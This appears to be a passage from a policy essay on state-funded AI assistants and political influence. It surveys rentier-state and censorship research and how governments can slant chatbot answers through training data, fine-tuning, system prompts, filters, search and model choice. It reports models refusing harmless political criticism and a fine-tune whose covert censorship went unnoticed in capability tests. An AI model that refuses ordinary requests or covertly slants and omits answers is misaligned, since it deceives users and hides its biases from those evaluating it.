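However, this doesn't prove that governments offering free AI want to influence the answers. A government may offer a benefit too small to buy loyalty simply because it thinks the benefit is useful. Malta's stated aim of giving people skills and confidence is plausible for a programme of this size. But the low price would also suit a government with worse intentions. If slanted answers changed what people believed, $138 million a year would be a cheap way to reach a whole population, compared with about $2 billion to give 575,000 people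 $3,500 each.

### How an assistant differs from land or a salary

Rentier-state theorists could mostly ignore the content of a benefit, because a plot of land or a monthly salary conveys no information. An AI assistant answers questions, including ones about the government that provides it, so the direction of its political effect is uncertain.

A good assistant could lead citizens to demand more of their government. A citizen could ask it to explain the national budget, compare a minister's promise with the published spending, and draft a complaint or a request for documents. Beblawi's untaxed citizen had little reason to do this work, and an assistant does not give her one, but it reduces the effort to a few minutes. The benefit would then work against the bargain it was supposed to support, and a ruler who understood this might prefer to give citizens cash instead.

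The opposite effect is also possible, and Ross's point about independent groups suggests how. People with a problem at work or with a landlord often go to a union, an advice centre or a neighbour. They may then discover that others have the same problem, and sometimes they organize. If people take their problems to a private chat instead, fewer of them will meet. The assistant might also refuse to help those who do want to organize, as Liu and colleagues found with Chinese-developed models. Neither effect depends on the subscription being worth much money.

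The evidence for this part of the rentier effect is the weakest. Ross had no good measure of civic groups, so he used the size of government as a substitute, assuming that a large government leaves less room for them. Larger governments were associated with less movement towards democracy, but controlling for government size left the oil coefficient unchanged. Also, no one knows whether people use an assistant in place of other people or in addition to them.

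An assistant is also easier to alter than other state benefits once people have received it. A Kuwaiti family that sold land to the state in 1952 kept the money, whatever it later thought of the emir. The state could stop paying a salary, but the employee and her colleagues would notice. A supplier can change an assistant's answers overnight for every user, and the users may never find out. The licence also forbids Maltese subscribers from selling what they have received, whereas Kuwaitis sold their rights to shares.

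A government could treat groups unequally more easily through an AI assistant than through jobs, because each user would see only her own answers. In Bahrain, people could compare who got government jobs and see that some groups did worse. An assistant could give fuller answers to one region or language group than to another. There is no sign that Malta or South Korea does this, and both offer the same terms to everyone. The danger would be greater in a country that already divides benefits by loyalty.

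Finally, the benefit may belong to a third party. If Andersen and Ross are right, oil strengthened governments only after they took it from foreign companies. A state that distributes ChatGPT is more like an oil producer in the 1950s, because a foreign company owns the asset, takes most of the profit and could withdraw. The government can announce the benefit and receive some gratitude for it, but it cannot guarantee that the service will last a second year or decide what the assistant says about a trial. Users may also credit OpenAI, whose name is on the product.

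By this comparison, South Korea's quotas and Saudi Arabia's ownership of Humain look like a nationalization of AI. They give a domestic government influence over the service, and it may then be able to shape the answers. Unlike the oil fields that governments seized, which brought them a large income, a national model costs money to train and run and may never earn it back. A state that wants one must therefore have another source of income or value something other than profit, such as independence from foreign suppliers or control over the model's answers.

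### The intelligence curse

So far the assistant has been a benefit that states pay for with other income. In *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine consider what would happen if AI itself became the income, and they compare advanced AI to oil. Governments and companies now invest in people's education, health and safety partly because they need people's work and the taxes on it. If AI could do most of that work more cheaply, the return on investing in people would fall. The AI's owners would no longer depend on everyone else, so ordinary people would lose the bargaining power that comes from being needed.

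This is Beblawi's third condition on a larger scale, with a few people producing the wealth and everybody else at most receiving a share. A free assistant would then look less like a training programme and more like an early payment from the owners of AI to people they no longer had to employ. President Lee's "data dividend" would sit between the two, because it would pay people for contributing their data and so keep their income tied to a contribution. The strength of that tie would depend on whether companies still needed the data.

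The best objection is that oil income weakens democracy under particular conditions, which may not hold for AI income. Oil money came from abroad and went straight to the government. In a country with private AI companies, AI income would go to shareholders first, and the state would have to tax it. Companies that pay most of a country's taxes would have strong views on how the government spent the money. Voters in an established democracy could also demand a share before the income became large. Ross observed that big oil discoveries had no visible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States, which were already rich when they found the oil.

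Drago and Laine partly answer this. Norway's oil never replaced Norwegian workers in general, who continued to pay taxes, run businesses and go on strike. Beblawi argued that rent from inside a country cannot last without a productive domestic economy, and he assumed that such an economy needed a productive class of people. Advanced AI could make the economy productive without that class. Elections would remain, but citizens would have lost the power to withhold their work, and companies that paid most of the taxes might influence the government more than voters did.

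Neither side can settle this with data from oil states, because none of them has automated most of its economy. The argument also has little bearing on Malta or South Korea in 2026, where people still earn most of the income that their governments tax. It matters more for how these programmes might develop. If a larger share of national income came to depend on AI, a government would need its citizens' taxes less, and the assistant it gave them would become one of the main ways they learned what that government was doing.

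## Benefits, censorship and surveillance: what research on digital authoritarianism predicts

Authoritarian governments usually combine benefits with censorship and surveillance: they restrict what people can read and monitor them for signs of opposition, and they now do much of this online. Research on digital authoritarianism, the use of digital technology to keep undemocratic governments in power, examines how benefits, censorship and surveillance affect one another. A government could use a national assistant for any of the three, because the assistant is a benefit, a source of information and a place where people write down what they want.

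### Surveillance as a substitute for benefits

Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that a ruler who can identify opponents provides fewer benefits to the public. This differs from a simple reading of rentier-state theory, which implies that a ruler who wants more control will provide more of them.

In Xu's theory, a dictator faces a few radical opponents and many moderate ones but cannot tell them apart, because people who fear punishment hide their views. Imprisoning the radicals would cost less than buying their support, and they might take the money and protest anyway. But he can't identify them, so he spends on things everyone can use, such as welfare and hospitals. This keeps the moderates at home, and a protest needs both groups to succeed. Once surveillance identifies the radicals, he can arrest them before they organize, and he has less need to keep the moderates content.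 Xu therefore predicts that surveillance will increase arrests and reduce general benefits.

Xu tested this with the Golden Shield Project, a Chinese police system whose first phase combined population databases, identity checks and internet monitoring. About 40 prefectures had completed that phase by 2005 and about 280 had not. Xu compared how spending changed in counties in the two groups, which removes the effect of any lasting differences between them. Counties with the completed system later spent between 3.6% and 11.6% more on public security, depending on the statistical model. The second phase added street cameras, and counties that piloted them recorded about 0.1 more political prisoners a year than other counties, a large increase relative to the average of 0.13.

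The evidence on benefits is more mixed. Spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly in counties with the completed system, but education spending showed no clear difference. The combined shortfall was about 60% larger than the extra security spending, so the counties did not simply move money from one budget to the other. In the camera pilots, hospital beds fell 2.4% behind, while the numbers of welfare centres and school pupils did not detectably change. Xu also counts lower farm output as a sign of reduced support, though counties chosen for city cameras may have been losing farmland to construction.

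If the authorities could read its conversations, a national assistant would help a ruler spend less on other benefits. Someone who asks it for help with a leaflet about a demonstration reveals more than a camera could. The assistant might cost $240 per person while pensions and clinics, which are worth far more, grew more slowly than they otherwise would have. To detect this, researchers would have to examine welfare budgets and arrests as well as the assistant's answers.

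Xu limits the theory to stable dictatorships that do not depend on rents such as oil revenue, because these have tighter budgets. A Gulf monarchy could afford both surveillance and benefits. The prediction therefore applies best to autocracies without much oil, and it does not apply to democracies such as Malta or South Korea.

People may also object less to this kind of surveillance than to an official who questions them. In *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences*, Xu (2023) describes an experiment with students in two regions of China in which digital surveillance damaged trust between people less than in-person surveillance did. Xu attributes the difference to the absence of a human intruder.

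Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, doubt that software can reliably find unknown opponents, because there are so few of them. Suppose one person in 10,000 is an opponent and the software classifies 99% of people correctly. Among a million people, it would flag 99 of the 100 opponents, along with about 10,000 people who had done nothing. Arresting everyone flagged would create new opponents, and checking each case would take up the time the software was supposed to save. People also learn which words and places to avoid.

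This weakens Xu's theory less than it might seem to. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works much better when the police already have a suspect. The police could look up a known activist's conversations without scanning everyone else's. A request for help with a banned march is also more direct evidence than a face in a crowd. But the people who plan such marches have the most reason to use a different assistant.

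A government can also use a public service against people without predicting anything. During the pandemic, China's Health Code system gave each person a green, yellow or red status, which could determine whether they were allowed to travel. In 2022, after a banking scandal in Henan province, local officials reportedly turned depositors' codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest. An assistant that issues certificates and applies for benefits could give officials a similar way to restrict people. The abuse in Henan became public because the depositors could see their codes change and had an obvious explanation. If an assistant became slower or less helpful for certain users, the abuse would be harder to detect.

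### A reputation for competence

Surveillance is most useful against people who already oppose the government. *Informational Autocrats* (Guriev and Treisman, 2019) focuses more on everyone else. It argues that many modern autocrats stay in power because most citizens wrongly believe that their rulers govern well.

Their model has a ruler, a small informed elite and the general public. The ruler may be competent or incompetent. Only the elite can tell which, and the public overthrows a ruler it believes to be incompetent. An incompetent ruler therefore has to censor the elite's messages or pay for its silence. He can also use propaganda to blame a poor economy on outside events. All of this uses money that could have raised living standards. Their earlier paper, *How Modern Dictators Survive*, found that censorship and payments to the elite can replace each other, while propaganda makes both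 more effective. The strategy works best in countries at a middle level of development, where the educated elite is still small enough to silence.

Their data fit this account. Among dictators who took power in the 1980s and lasted at least five years, 62% had more than ten political killings a year, compared with 28% of those who took power in the 2000s. In the leaders' speeches they analyzed, words about public services made up 0.12% of the total for violent dictators, 0.32% for democratic leaders and 0.58% for informational autocrats, though this last group had only five members. In surveys from countries with little press freedom, university graduates were up to 8 percentage points less likely than other people to say that the media had a lot of freedom. This doesn't prove that propaganda caused the difference, since graduates may also care more about the press, but the gap disappeared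 where the press was free.

An informational autocrat has a reason to provide an assistant, because a free, modern service that works well is evidence of his competence. He would want it to be excellent at helping with homework and tax forms. He would care more about what it told people about hospital waiting times, corruption or growth than about making it recite an ideology. On those subjects, he would rather it left information out than refused to answer, because a refusal shows that he has something to hide.

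The ruler might not need the assistant to omit anything. Guriev and Treisman describe how such rulers prosecute critics for ordinary crimes, preferably embarrassing ones such as corruption. If a court had convicted the jailed journalist of tax fraud instead of spreading false information, an assistant could accurately report the charge, verdict and sentence and still give citizens only the government's version. To avoid this, it would also have to report what her lawyers and colleagues said about why she was prosecuted.

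An honest assistant would be more dangerous to an informational autocrat than to a ruler who relies on force. Informational autocrats depend on most people knowing less than the elite, and a good assistant could summarize for anyone what economists and foreign journalists say about the government. In the model, an informed group that grows too large becomes too expensive to silence. These rulers therefore have a strong motive to influence an assistant or to steer people away from foreign ones. Even full control of an assistant would have limits, because people who have lost their jobs know that the economy is in trouble whatever a chatbot tells them.

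### Fear, friction and flooding in a chatbot

The political scientist Margaret Roberts studies how a government can censor people without their noticing. In her 2018 book *Censored*, she divides China's methods into fear, friction and flooding. She explained the same three methods in her 2017 *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*. The chatbot versions in the last column are extrapolations from her definitions.

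| Method | On the Chinese internet | In a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | Punishment for speech, mainly of journalists, activists and people with many followers | A warning that the question may be illegal or that the provider may report it |
| Friction | Blocked websites and deleted posts, which make information slower or more expensive to find | A refusal, an error message or advice to look elsewhere |
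| Flooding | About 448 million distracting posts a year from people working for the government | A long answer about official achievements with little on the actual question |

Roberts compares friction to a tax. Anyone in China can reach a blocked website through a virtual private network (VPN), but it takes time and often money, and surveys found that only 3% to 5% of urban residents used one. Many people who knew about VPNs but didn't use one told researchers that they had no reason to, didn't know how or found it too much bother. Very few mentioned fear. Only half of urban internet users knew that the blocking system existed, and Roberts thinks many people mistake censorship for a technical fault. When journalists asked about Navalny's death, GigaChat's reply was to try again in an hour, which would be easy to mistake for a fault as well.

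The size of the tax depends on how easily people can reach alternatives. Someone in Malta who is refused an answer can open another chatbot in a few seconds, but someone in a country that blocks foreign assistants would have to pay for a VPN and take some risk. An assistant also makes most other information very easy to get, so people who are used to instant answers may be less willing to search for one it withholds. Roberts adds that the tax is regressive, since the people who get around the blocks tend to be richer and better educated. A national assistant might divide people similarly, with those who can afford foreign products comparing answers and the rest relying on the free one.

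Language models have made flooding, the practice of distracting people with large numbers of government posts, much cheaper. China pays people to write these posts, and everyone sees the same ones. A language model can write each user a new official answer to their exact question, in their own language, for almost nothing. Readers can learn to skip a propaganda post, but a fluent reply to their own question is harder to recognize as propaganda.

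Friction works badly when it is sudden. In September 2014 China blocked Instagram during protests in Hong Kong, and Roberts believes people downloaded millions of VPNs to get their photographs back. According to Stanford REAP's *China's Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*, these users soon moved from pictures of pop stars to banned political sites. A government that planned to restrict its assistant would therefore do better to start on the first day, before people got used to full answers. If it waited for a crisis, it would restrict the assistant just when people most wanted information.

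Earlier research by Roberts, Gary King and Jennifer Pan found that Chinese censors prioritized posts about collective action and let through much criticism of the government. If a government applied the same priorities to a chatbot, asking it to criticize a minister would be a poor test of its independence, and asking it for help with a petition or a march would be a better one.

### What people do with free access

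If friction is the main reason people don't read censored news, removing it should change what they read. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested this at two universities in Beijing. They recruited 1,807 students in November 2015. Of these, 331 already had a way around the blocks, and Chen and Yang randomly divided the other 1,476 into four groups:

| Group | Students |
|---|---|
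| Free uncensored internet for 18 months | 313 |
| Free uncensored internet and encouragement to read foreign news | 650 |
| Encouragement only | 328 |
| Neither | 185 |

The encouragement lasted four months. For the first two, students received newsletters about foreign news sites. For the next two, they received quizzes whose answers were on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. There were four rounds of quizzes, and students earned $2.50 in each round if they answered correctly.

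Free access alone changed very little. Only 55% of the students who received it without encouragement activated it, while 86% of those who won a free video-streaming account activated that account within a week. Fewer than 5% of the students who actively used the uncensored internet regularly read foreign news. The newsletters had hardly any effect, but the quizzes raised reading of the *New York Times* from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week among students who had activated their access. Much of that increase lasted after the payments stopped. At the end, about 23% of the students who had received both access and encouragement paid to renew their access.

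Reading the news also changed the students' opinions. Their trust in the central government was 1.58 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 10, than that of students who had not been reading it, and they were 13.5 percentage points more likely to plan on graduate study abroad. They were no more likely to join protests. Chen and Yang conclude that the students had underestimated how much they could learn from foreign news. Fear seems a less likely explanation, since a $2.50 payment would hardly have overcome it. Yang told the American Economic Association that people need to be told where to look.

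The participants were students at elite universities, and about a quarter dropped out before the final survey, though at similar rates in each group. Chen and Yang used the results to simulate giving every student free access. In the simulation, free access alone raised the share who could answer a question about the Panama Papers, a leak, censored in China, about offshore wealth, by only 3 percentage points. Adding encouragement raised the share to 98%.

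A government could therefore leave ChatGPT available, make its own slanted assistant the default and expect most people never to compare the two. This would cost less than blocking foreign products and look more liberal. The availability of an uncensored assistant is thus weak evidence that citizens are well informed.

However, the students had to visit a news site specifically for news, while people use an assistant for many things. Someone who already does her homework with a foreign assistant can also ask it about a trial. This should make the low demand for political news less of a barrier in South Korea, where most users of generative AI already rely on foreign products. On the other hand, an assistant mostly answers the questions people ask, so it is less likely than a newspaper's front page to tell a student about the Panama Papers if she has never heard of them.

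The experiment also suggests how a government could protect its citizens from a slanted assistant if it wanted to. General information about better sources had little effect, but a small reward for finding a particular fact in one of them had a lasting effect. A course like Malta's could have people ask two assistants the same political question and list what each answer leaves out.

### Beyond China, and beyond autocracies

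Most of this evidence comes from China before chatbots were in common use. Xu's data end in 2017, as does the Beijing experiment. China also has good domestic replacements for most of the sites it blocks, so its citizens give up little by staying behind the firewall. A small autocracy with no comparable products would annoy a far larger share of its citizens by blocking foreign ones. Chen and Yang ask whether China's strategy would work in a country too small to support its own media companies. This obstacle will matter less as it becomes cheaper to adapt an existing model.

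The psychology behind these results may not be specific to dictatorships. Chen and Yang note that a temporary push could also create a lasting news habit in a society without censorship. If people in democracies also underestimate the value of some information and so don't look for it, a default assistant could shape what they know without blocking anything.

Elected governments can use money for the same purpose. Guriev and Treisman describe the border between weak democracies and informational autocracies as fuzzy, and think Silvio Berlusconi in Italy and Cristina Kirchner in Argentina combined features of both. They classify Viktor Orbán's Hungary as an informational autocracy, but any elected government with an advertising budget could use one of its methods. Orbán's government withheld state advertising from critical radio stations, which left them vulnerable to takeovers by its allies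 and made it unnecessary to censor their broadcasts.

Recent work on language models describes similar pressure through purchasing. *Information Access of the Oppressed* (2026) opens with Donald Trump's July 2025 executive order, which prohibits federal agencies from buying models that incorporate concepts such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use the methods that make AI models behave as intended, discusses American pressure on technology companies alongside Chinese law. The comparison is useful but limited, because the American order is public, opponents can challenge it in court, and a later president can withdraw it. The order also applies only to what the government buys for itself, although a supplier might find it cheaper to change the model for everyone than to maintain a separate version.

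A national assistant gives an elected government more of this kind of influence than an ordinary purchase does, because the state pays for what citizens read. If South Korea's annual review removed an operator whose assistant was popular but critical of the government, the other operators would not need written instructions to make their assistants less critical.

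## The technical points at which a state can change an assistant's answers

A government can change an assistant's answers at six points: the text the model learns from, its post-training, the system prompt, the filters, the web pages the assistant searches, and the choice of which model answers a question. Influencing the training text can take years, while adding a line to a system prompt takes minutes. Most of the evidence comes from Chinese services and from xAI, an American company that altered its own chatbot. A state that owned or commissioned an assistant could use the same methods.

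### Training text

Developers decide which collections of text to train on and what to remove from them. But much of the text comes from the web, so a government that controls its country's media also affects what developers find there. It already pays for those media to persuade its own citizens, so any influence on language models costs it nothing extra.

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, traced this influence in six studies. They first collected about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted for newspapers or selected for Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of training text, for long passages from these articles. About 3.1 million documents contained such passages, which was 1.64% of the total and 41 times the number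 of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who excluded those sites would still have collected most of the official text.

Companies do not publish the training data of their commercial models, so the researchers gave several of these models the first half of phrases typical of state media. The models completed between 3% and 10% of these phrases almost word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web. This suggests that their training data included state media too.

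To test whether such text changes answers, the researchers further trained Llama 2, an open-weight model with little Chinese in its training data, on scripted articles. After only 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Training on random Chinese web pages or on other Chinese news about the same subjects had a weaker effect. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles it answered that China is a democratic country. The effect was strongest in Chinese but also appeared in Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean, which both share with Chinese some of the units of text that the model processes.

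This experiment probably exaggerates the effect the same articles would have in ordinary training. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an account by the same researchers, points out that recently added documents influence a model more. This makes tests of commercial models important. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time on questions about China, but chose it about half the time on other questions.

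The pattern extends beyond China. Waight and colleagues tested 37 countries, including Malta, that are each home to at least 70% of their national language's speakers. The less free a country's press, the more the answers in its language favoured the government compared with the answers in English. Messing, a co-author, repeated the test on current models and 38 countries and found a correlation of −0.89, close to a perfect inverse relationship. People who write in a country's language may also view its government more kindly than foreigners do, which could contribute to the pattern. The Llama experiment partly answers this objection, because scripted articles changed the answers more than other Chinese news did.

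States have most influence in small languages, where a few outlets can supply a large share of the text. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, found that state media supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in a large web collection, 8.3% of the Turkmen pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones. Some of these outlets are editorially independent. Governments control the outlets that published about 59% of the Uyghur state-media pages. The share for Chinese was 0.2%, but Li and colleagues counted only pages on the outlets' own sites and so missed copies elsewhere.

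State media made up less than 1% of all English pages, but the share of those state media pages that came from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the latest jump to publishers blocking AI companies from collecting their pages. Independent broadcasters did this far more than controlled ones, so blocking protects their journalism but also leaves governments with a larger share of the remaining news.

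Developers can also remove official text. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model meant to treat languages more equally, whose developers filtered Russian state propaganda out of its training data. They argued that Russian law suppresses opposing views, so unfiltered text would give the model a one-sided picture, and they cited the domains that Latvia's media regulator had restricted. A democratic state's media restrictions can therefore help justify what developers exclude from training data.

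Training text is a slow and imprecise way for a government to get the answer it wants. Changing the text cannot affect what a finished model says about a trial that began last week, and the slant may be weaker in another language. A bilingual user might notice the difference, but someone who reads only one of the answers has little reason to suspect anything. The text may also be slanted without a government having ordered it. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* distinguishes between bias that models inherit from society and restrictions that a government requires companies to impose.

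### Post-training

The supplier controls post-training, so a state that wants to change a model at this stage has to own, pay, persuade or compel the supplier. Once the supplier agrees, the change costs far less than retraining the model. OpenAI makes such changes by adding new layers to a finished model, according to Albergotti. Subtle adjustments can also help a model make better use of dialect samples that were already in its training text.

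Training a model to follow a political line may take very few examples. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small open-weight model on 1,000 examples meant to improve its reasoning, plus 30 censored answers about Taiwan. The model then gave censored answers to 191 of 200 other questions about Taiwan, while its mathematics and science scores barely fell. A buyer who tested only its general ability would have missed the censorship. With more censored examples, the model also censored more answers on other sensitive topics and more often skipped its written reasoning on ordinary science questions.

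The same researchers examined R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released for anyone to download. They collected 10,030 English questions that R1 censored, excluding any that at least one of three American models had flagged as unsafe. R1 openly refused 2.7% of them and answered the rest with a standard statement favourable to China. For example, it answered a question about the history of Taiwan's independence movement with a statement that Taiwan had always been part of China. When the researchers translated the questions, R1 censored nearly 100% in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. They suggest that these gaps may reflect how much attention each language received in training.

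Newer models may refuse even less. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) compared three generations of one model family on questions about subjects such as Tiananmen and Tibet. Refusals fell from 25% to zero, while a score for how closely the answers followed the Chinese government's account rose to its maximum. Counting only refusals would have wrongly suggested that censorship had ended. The size of the shift is uncertain, however, because an AI model assigned the score, and Frank found that AI judges reported political evasion two to three times as often as human readers did.

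Post-training can also make a model refuse too much. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese-developed models refused some political criticism that involved no attempt to organize people, although the models could distinguish criticism from organizing when asked. In Chinese, the models deflected more often than they refused. A company that faces punishment for a forbidden answer but not for an unnecessary refusal has good reason to accept excessive refusals.

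Restrictions in a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are copied along with it. A ministry that built its national assistant on a downloaded Chinese model could therefore give its citizens the Chinese government's view of Taiwan without intending to. The ministry could also retrain the model to change its answers. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) notes that independent groups have changed the behaviour of DeepSeek's R1 without retraining it from scratch.

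### The system prompt

An operator can change a system prompt for every user at once, with almost no effort. The best-documented cases involve Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, a change to its prompt briefly blocked results saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI's co-founder blamed an employee who had made the change without approval (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).

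That May, Grok referred to a "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that *Elon Musk's AI company apologises for 'Hitler' messages sent by Grok model* (The Brussels Times) describes as a baseless conspiracy theory. xAI acknowledged that a change to Grok's response software had steered it towards a particular political topic.

In early July, xAI gave Grok a new prompt that instructed it to assume subjective views from the media were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. Fortune (2025) reports that Grok soon told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the instruction about political incorrectness the same day, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok,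 started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

xAI later said that an update late on 7 July had accidentally brought back old instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), xAI blamed three passages, including one that told Grok it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct and another that told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Even xAI's engineers had to run experiments to find out which lines had caused the problem.

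To measure the political effect of xAI's changes, The New York Times asked Grok 41 questions from NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago. It tested Grok with the system prompts that xAI had used at different times, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. By 11 July, more than half the answers had moved to the right, especially those on the government and the economy. About a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion, had moved to the left, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). An operator can therefore change a model's politics within days, but can't precisely control how each answer moves.

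People noticed these changes quickly because Grok posted many of its answers in public. A national assistant answers in private, so a similar change might go unnoticed for longer. Publishing the prompt helps, and xAI now does so. But the old instructions reached Grok through another part of the software, so a published prompt is reliable only if it includes everything the model receives.

### Filters, and DeepSeek with and without them

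The company that runs the service also controls its filters and can add a name to them within hours of an arrest, so filters work much better than training for breaking news.

Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, studied filters in five Chinese chatbots in March 2025. They asked 80 sensitive questions in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese, five times each. They also recorded the data that each service sent to the browser, which let them see text the service had generated but then hidden from the user. They found blocks when the question arrived, around the web search, and while the answer was appearing.

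Of the 240 versions of the questions, Baidu's chatbot blocked 186 at least once, DeepSeek blocked 88, and ByteDance's Doubao blocked only 14. All five companies are subject to Chinese law, so these differences presumably reflect each company's own decisions about how to comply.

Filters that checked the question were very consistent, but those that checked the answer were not, because the model worded its answer differently each time. For 349 questions, a service blocked the answer at least once, but it did so in all five attempts for only 29 of them. Some of the blocked questions were harmless. When asked who leads China, Alibaba's Qwen sent a correct answer naming Xi Jinping, but the screen displayed a warning about inappropriate content. Blocking also varied by language. Qwen blocked two of the three questions about disputed sovereignty in English but usually answered the same two in Chinese.

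Users can notice many of these blocks, especially when an answer disappears as they read it, but others are harder to recognize. Doubao's refusals resemble ordinary replies, and Baidu's chatbot sometimes displayed only the first word or two of a completed answer, which a user could mistake for a technical fault.

People can use DeepSeek's models without its app, which makes it possible to distinguish the app's filters from restrictions in the model itself. The filters run on the company's servers, so they are absent from the downloaded version. The app often blocked its own answer about China's leader because a separate program removed the answer after the model had named Xi. R1 itself produced the standard statements about Taiwan that Naseh and colleagues collected, so they would appear even on a private computer. The app blocked a question about what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989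 before the model could answer it, and the downloaded R1 also refused to discuss the square's history.

The studies cannot show exactly how much of the censorship comes from each part, because Ablove and colleagues tested DeepSeek's V3 model in the app, while Naseh and colleagues worked mainly with R1 and used different questions. But together they show that removing the filters does not restore a full answer on every subject. Outsiders can rarely make even this comparison when a model's weights are secret.

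### Search sources

An assistant that searches the web bases part of its answer on the pages it finds. The operator chooses the search engine and how to rank the results. A government can influence the results from outside by publishing more pages, or by blocking or prosecuting those who publish different ones.

Li and colleagues tested the effect with 720 questions about 251 disputed territories. They gave four models, all from 2024, articles from the state media of the countries involved, and the answers moved towards those countries' claims. When the articles came only from the country whose language the question was in, answers in different languages diverged most if the articles were in English and aimed at foreign readers. Mixing articles from all the claimants made the answers more consistent, but they agreed less often with Wikipedia, which the researchers used as their standard of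 accuracy. (Articles from Wikipedia itself usually improved the score, which is hardly surprising with Wikipedia as the answer key.)

Commercial preferences can have a similar effect. Ablove and colleagues found that 45% of the search results in Baidu's chatbot linked to Baidu's own site, and that 22% of those in Doubao linked to a news platform owned by Doubao's parent company. A national assistant might likewise prefer official sites, which would be sensible for a question about pension rules but much less so for one about a minister's trial.

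A model can also develop such a preference without being instructed to. In July 2025 users found that Grok 4 often looked up Musk's posts before answering controversial questions, although its system prompt contained no instruction to do so. xAI said this was not the policy it wanted and promised to fix the model, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). Users could discover this because they could see the searches. If an assistant lists its sources, users can notice when every link leads to the same ministry, but they can't see which pages the search engine left out.

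### Which model answers

Many services use more than one model, and the operator decides which one answers each question. Choosing between models costs little if they are already running, and users may never learn that the operator made a choice.

The difference can be very large even among models from the same company. On the 10,030 questions that R1 censored, DeepSeek's V3 censored about 13%. Six smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output censored 0.3% or less. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) states that R1's censorship passes to models trained on it, but by these figures very little of it did. The researchers selected the questions because R1 censored them, which exaggerates the gap. Even so, the same question could produce an official statement from one model and a normal answer from another.

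South Korea's operators, which combine several developers' models, could change the answers by accident. Waight and colleagues found that larger models from the same company showed a wider gap between their answers in Chinese and English. If a shortage of processors forced an operator to switch to a smaller model, the political content of the answers might change along with their quality.

### The jailed critic at each layer

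Suppose again that a citizen asks whether the journalist who reported on deaths in a state hospital was treated fairly. State intervention at each of the six points could produce a different answer.

| Layer | What could have changed | What the citizen might read |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Years of official articles describe such reporting as disinformation | An account that leans towards the government, perhaps with a fuller one in English |
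| Post-training | Examples teach the model a standard reply about the courts | A fluent assurance that an independent court applied the law |
| System prompt | A new line tells the assistant to treat court judgments as settled | The charge and sentence, without her lawyers' objections |
| Filter | Her name is on a list | An error message, or an answer that vanishes |
| Search sources | The search returns only the court's press release and the state news agency | An accurate summary of the official version, with links |
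| Choice of model | The operator sends questions about trials to its most cautious model | A polite refusal from an assistant that answers most other questions well |

A government could combine these methods. On the day of the verdict, a filter could block her name while officials decided what the assistant should say. A new system prompt could then replace the refusals with a short factual answer, and official articles about the case could enter the next model's training text.

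The type of programme determines which points a government can reach. Malta distributes a retail product, so it would need OpenAI's or Microsoft's agreement to change the prompt, the filters or the post-training. It can still publish official pages in Maltese, which may appear in search results and in the training data of later models. South Korea's operators control every layer of their services except the original training of models they take from other developers, and the ministry can put pressure on those operators. Saudi Arabia owns Humain and its model, so it could give the company instructions about any layer.

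The citizen can sometimes guess which layer was responsible. An answer that disappears from the screen suggests a filter, and a sudden change in answers about old events suggests a new prompt or a different model. But a fluent summary that leaves out her lawyers' objections could come from almost any of the six layers. To find the cause, an investigator would need the supplier's records of the prompt, the search results and the model that answered, and even then might not be able to separate the effects of training text from those of post-training.

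## China's rules for generative AI output

Before a company can offer a chatbot to the public in mainland China, it must show the authorities how it controls the training text, the model's answers and the filters. China has published more detailed requirements for this than any other country, ranging from a political slogan to measurable percentages. They apply whether or not the state pays for the service.

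### From a slogan to a list of bans

Seven Chinese central government agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in July 2023, and these basic rules took effect that August. Article 4 requires companies and users to uphold the "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes harmony and patriotism but also democracy and freedom. The list alone would give a company little idea of which answers to block, but the article specifically prohibits inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, endangering national security, harming the nation's image, encouraging separatism and undermining social stability. It also bans the promotion of terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and obscenity, along with false and harmful information.

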